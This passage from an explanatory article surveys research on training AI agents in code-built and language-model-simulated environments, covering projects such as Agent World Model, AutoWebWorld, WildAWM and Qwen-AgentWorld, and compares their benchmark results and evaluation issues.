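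Practicing in a self-contained world is cheaper and safer, but it is useful only if the agent's new skills carry over to other environments. Researchers therefore test trained agents on outside benchmarks, whose tasks and environments weren't part of the training.

### Worlds built from code

For Agent World Model, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, had GPT-5 generate 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks. It worked as follows:

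1. GPT-5 started from the names of 100 popular websites and wrote 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop.
2. For each scenario, it wrote ten tasks that a user might want to do.
3. It designed a database that made those tasks possible, and filled it with sample data.
4. It wrote the tools that agents use to read and change the database, about 35 per environment.
5. For each task, it wrote code that compares the database before and after an attempt.

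A program ran the generated code and returned any error messages to GPT-5 for correction. The process cost about $57 per 100 environments. Because the tasks came first, GPT-5 could build each world around them. The developers of an existing galaxy would have to devise tasks to fit it, and might find that it offers agents little to do.

GPT-5 judges whether an attempt succeeded, using the result of the code's database comparison and a record of the attempt. This worked better than using either the code or the judge alone. On one benchmark, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 65.94 after training with the combined check, 60.00 with code alone and 55.46 with the judge alone. Unlike the code-only check, the combined check also gave a small reward for partly completed tasks, which may explain some of the difference between those two scores.

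One reason for adding a judge is that bugs in an environment's code can make an agent fail even when it does everything right. Two language models reviewed a sample of 100 environments and found bugs in 74% and 83% of them. Most affected only a few tools or unusual inputs, but by the two models' counts, bugs blocked 14% and 11.5% of the tasks.

The researchers trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on 526 of the environments. The 8-billion-parameter version gained 12.1 points on BFCLv3, which tests whether models call functions correctly. It also gained 7.0 points on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and 4.5 on MCP-Universe, which uses real online tools. Most of the improvement on BFCLv3 was on easy tasks, with a gain of 26.7 points on tasks with the fewest function calls and 1.1 on those with the most.

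Training the smallest model on only 10 environments made it much worse, probably because it learned habits that worked only there. Training on 100 gave substantial gains, and 526 gave more. An agent trained in an endless galaxy may have the same problem as the model trained on 10. A new seed changes the planets but not the commands or rules, so in this sense the galaxy may count as only one environment.

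AutoWebWorld has just 29 websites, but the rules of each are fully explicit. Wu and colleagues describe a site as a finite state machine, a list of the states it can be in and the actions that move it from one to another. For example, "Add to cart" becomes available only after the customer has chosen a size and colour. Language models write this list and build a working site from it. A program then searches the list for the shortest route to a goal, such as a completed order, and follows that route on the site. If a button is missing or doesn't work, the program discards the route.

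This produced 11,663 working solutions, which averaged 22 steps and cost $0.04 each. Earlier collections from real websites cost $0.15 to $1.00 per recording. A solution succeeds if it reaches a goal state, so no judge is needed. The same method would suit a galaxy of planets connected by star lanes.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots, on about 16,000 examples from these solutions. Its success rate on WebVoyager, a benchmark of real websites, rose from 5.62% to 27.42%. A smaller version's rate rose from 3.96% to 15.09%. The training was closer to imitation than exploration, because the model learned from solutions that the program had already found. Live sites are awkward even for testing, and the researchers kept only the nine most stable websites because others denied the agent access or displayed checks to keep out bots.

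WildAWM, which has the same first author as Agent World Model, creates whole simulated personal computers (Wang, Wu and colleagues, *Agent World Model in the Wild*, October 2026). A coding agent invents people and plans their daily activities. For each day, it writes a program that adds messages, orders and files to the person's computer. The system keeps the result only if two runs of that program produce exactly the same state. The computers also have copies of 15 websites.

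The project produced 341 environment-task pairs. In one, the agent helps an audio-visual technician choose a surge protector. It has to find an approval in a chat, compare three files, add the right product to a shopping cart, write a note and message a colleague. Two products have identical specifications, so the agent must look at their photographs to find the white one with a digital display. Scripts then check the cart, the note, the message and a results file, and the agent succeeds only if every check passes.

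Each task must also pass five tests before anyone trains on it. Its check has to fail when the agent has done nothing. At least one of six trial attempts must succeed, and the task can't be too easy. Two language-model judges must agree with the scripts on every attempt. Finally, the system gives one judge the opposite verdict and rejects the task if the judge changes its answer.

These tests seem to matter as much as the worlds do. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on recordings of successful attempts, and its average score on three outside benchmarks and their own test tasks rose from 22.25 to 31.86. The score rose to only 22.56 when they left out the requirement that judges agree with the scripts, and to 24.08 when they left out the test for tasks that were already complete.

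In the main experiment, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's average over eight outside benchmarks rose from 42.84 to 53.42, and Qwen3.5-4B's rose from 21.83 to 30.04. Both models first imitated 100 recordings of GLM-5.2, a stronger model, and then practised on their own. Without the imitation stage, the larger model reached 48.11, so practice alone gave about half of its gain.

These three projects show that worlds with rules in code can teach agents skills they can use elsewhere. They don't show that a Web World Model would do so, because in these projects no language model writes new descriptions while the agent explores. The text is already in the website, database or files when an attempt starts.

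### Worlds that a language model simulates

In WebWorld (February 2026), Xiao and colleagues trained language models on more than a million recorded interactions with real sites to predict the text and structure of the next page after an action. They cite Feng and colleagues' paper when proposing simulated practice for agents, but their simulator runs without an underlying website and doesn't enforce any rules in code.

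Agents first explored these simulated pages with a vague goal, such as booking a flight to somewhere. A language model then turned the recording of that exploration into a specific task, and the agent tried to complete it. The researchers collected 8,000 recordings and kept only the successful ones. Training on them raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 9.8% to 20.7% on WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, and from 49.4% to 59.3% on MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks. Qwen3-14B gained 9.2 percentage points on WebArena and 8.3 on MiniWoB++.

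Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that WebWorld tends to predict overly optimistic results for an agent's actions. If an agent enters an invalid date, the simulated site may book the flight anyway, and an attempt that should have failed could enter the training data as a success.

In June 2026, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) presented a larger simulator that covers seven kinds of environment, including websites, phones and computer terminals. The researchers used it to simulate 4,000 environments for OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant. A model trained in them improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench. When Qwen3.6-Plus, which had no special training as a simulator, simulated the environments instead, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8. So a general-purpose language model may not simulate environments well enough to train agents.

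Practice in a plain simulation helped agents that use software tools only a little. Their average score on the Tool Decathlon benchmark fell from 32.4 to 31.5, and their score on MCPMark rose from 21.5 to 24.6. The scores reached 36.1 and 33.8 when the researchers gave the simulator instructions to make practice harder, for example by returning errors or incomplete results. These instructions also specified the final state required for success, so the improvement may come partly from giving the simulator better information.

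For web search, the Qwen Team created 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows. Database queries supplied the correct answers to the tasks, while the simulator wrote the search results and web pages. Each search result could reveal only part of the answer, so the agent had to open pages and combine what it found.

The agent was then tested on the real web with WideSearch, a benchmark that involves collecting facts into tables. Training had raised its score from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent that started from the same model but practised with a live search engine reached 45.6 after the same number of training steps (60). The first agent learned to open more pages per task, going from 2.5 to 4.0, while the second went from 2.5 to 1.5 because real search results often contained enough information.

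This is good evidence that simulated practice can be better than real practice. But the agents' exercises also differed, because only the simulator withheld information. The missing comparison is an agent trained with a live search engine whose results a program has shortened. If that agent did just as well, the advantage would come from the harder exercise rather than the simulation.

### Code against simulation

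Wang, Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches by training one set of agents in the code-built environments of Agent World Model and another set with GPT-5 predicting what the tools would return. Both sets had the same tasks and tools. The table gives overall scores on the three outside benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Size of Qwen3 model | Before training | Simulated by GPT-5 | Built from code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
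| BFCLv3 | 4B | 54.92 | 55.52 | 64.50 |
| | 8B | 53.83 | 52.53 | 65.94 |
| | 14B | 61.25 | 67.68 | 70.18 |
| τ²-bench | 4B | 15.83 | 13.67 | 22.57 |
| | 8B | 26.44 | 31.30 | 33.45 |
| | 14B | 36.69 | 31.39 | 39.03 |
| MCP-Universe | 4B | 6.15 | 6.15 | 6.70 |
| | 8B | 6.70 | 6.15 | 11.17 |
| | 14B | 8.38 | 10.62 | 12.29 |

Agents trained in code environments scored higher in all nine comparisons, and in four of them simulated training left the agent worse than before. But some differences are tiny. The MCP-Universe scores are consistent with a test of 179 tasks, so the 4B model gained only one task.

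Wang, Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage to code's more consistent states. If a language-model simulator still lists an order as active after an agent cancels it, the agent can't learn what its action did. Code is also faster, because the simulator has to call the model at every step.

However, GPT-5 was a general-purpose model working from a prompt. The Qwen Team's results suggest that a specially trained simulator would do better, but neither team has compared one with code-built environments on the same tasks. On QwenClawBench, one agent gained 7.1 points from the Qwen Team's simulated worlds, and a different agent gained 3.6 from WildAWM. These gains don't show which approach is better, because the second agent started almost ten points higher and the projects used different tasks and training methods.

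Researchers also haven't compared either approach with a Web World Model. Li, Jin and colleagues suggest future research on environments that combine explicit rules with neural networks. The Qwen Team's fictional search worlds are probably the closest so far, because a database supplies the facts and a language model presents them. But searching doesn't change a world, so those experiments don't test whether the model can correctly describe a place after an agent has changed it, for example by burning down a village.

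### What generated text adds to training

If briefings follow a template, an agent might learn that the third line always gives the risk and stop reading the rest. Varied wording could teach it to read for meaning. The benefit may be small if the language model writing the briefings keeps repeating the same few ideas.

None of these projects separately tested whether generated text helps train agents. A simple experiment would train two copies of an agent on the same tasks in the same galaxy. One would read template briefings, and the other would read generated briefings with the same facts. The experiment would then test both agents on descriptions written by people. If they scored the same, the text would not be worth generating for training.

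An agent can also learn things from generated text that are false in the real world. Suppose the developers check the agent's travel plans against the travel atlas's guides, and the Innsbruck guide wrongly lists a midnight cable car, as in the earlier example. The agent gets a reward if it plans to take that cable car, and may later give a real tourist the same advice.

An agent doesn't necessarily learn a false statement by reading it during training. In Agent World Model, training directly adjusts only the probabilities of the agent's own actions, not those of the text it receives. A false time in a timetable becomes a problem mainly when the agent earns a reward by relying on it. The risk is greater if the agent also learns to predict its environment's output. The Qwen Team describe another group's experiment in which adding such prediction roughly doubled performance on a benchmark of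 terminal tasks. In the travel atlas, the same method would directly teach the agent the invented timetable.

The Qwen Team avoided simulating real search results because an agent in a fictional world can't confuse invented facts with real ones as easily, and it can't answer from memory without searching. In one such world, 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030. Another ranks smartphones in 2029. It is less clearly separated from reality because it uses real brand names for invented models, so inventing the brands too would be safer.

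Agents can also learn bad habits. If a simulator accepts every form an agent submits, the agent has no reason to check for error messages. A world with rules in code can have a similar fault if its developers forget to include failures. For example, an agent trained in a galaxy where every jump succeeds won't learn what to do when its ship runs out of fuel.

### Using the same worlds as a test

Testing needs fewer attempts than training, but every agent must face the same conditions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, lists exact reproducibility among the advantages of worlds that run as code. The developers of a Web World Model should generate, check and save all the briefings before the first agent starts, so that every agent also gets the same text.

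New seeds would help keep the test fair. If agents might have seen the old planets during training, developers could switch to an unused galaxy and have code calculate the new answers. They would also need to check that the new tasks are about as hard as the old ones, because otherwise a higher score might only mean that the new galaxy is easier.

Synthetic tasks can be hard enough to challenge leading models. GPT-6 Astra solved about 60% of WildAWM's 33 test tasks on its first attempt and failed to solve nine (27.3%) in eight attempts. With so few tasks, small differences between agents' scores mean little.

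A good score in a fictional world also doesn't prove that an agent can use real websites. To check, researchers could test 20 agents in both places and compare the rankings. Wu and colleagues tested two. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 20% of tasks on the synthetic websites and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 16%. On WebVoyager, which uses real websites, they scored 26.51% and 26.11%. The order was the same, but the synthetic test had only 25 tasks, so the agents were one task apart.
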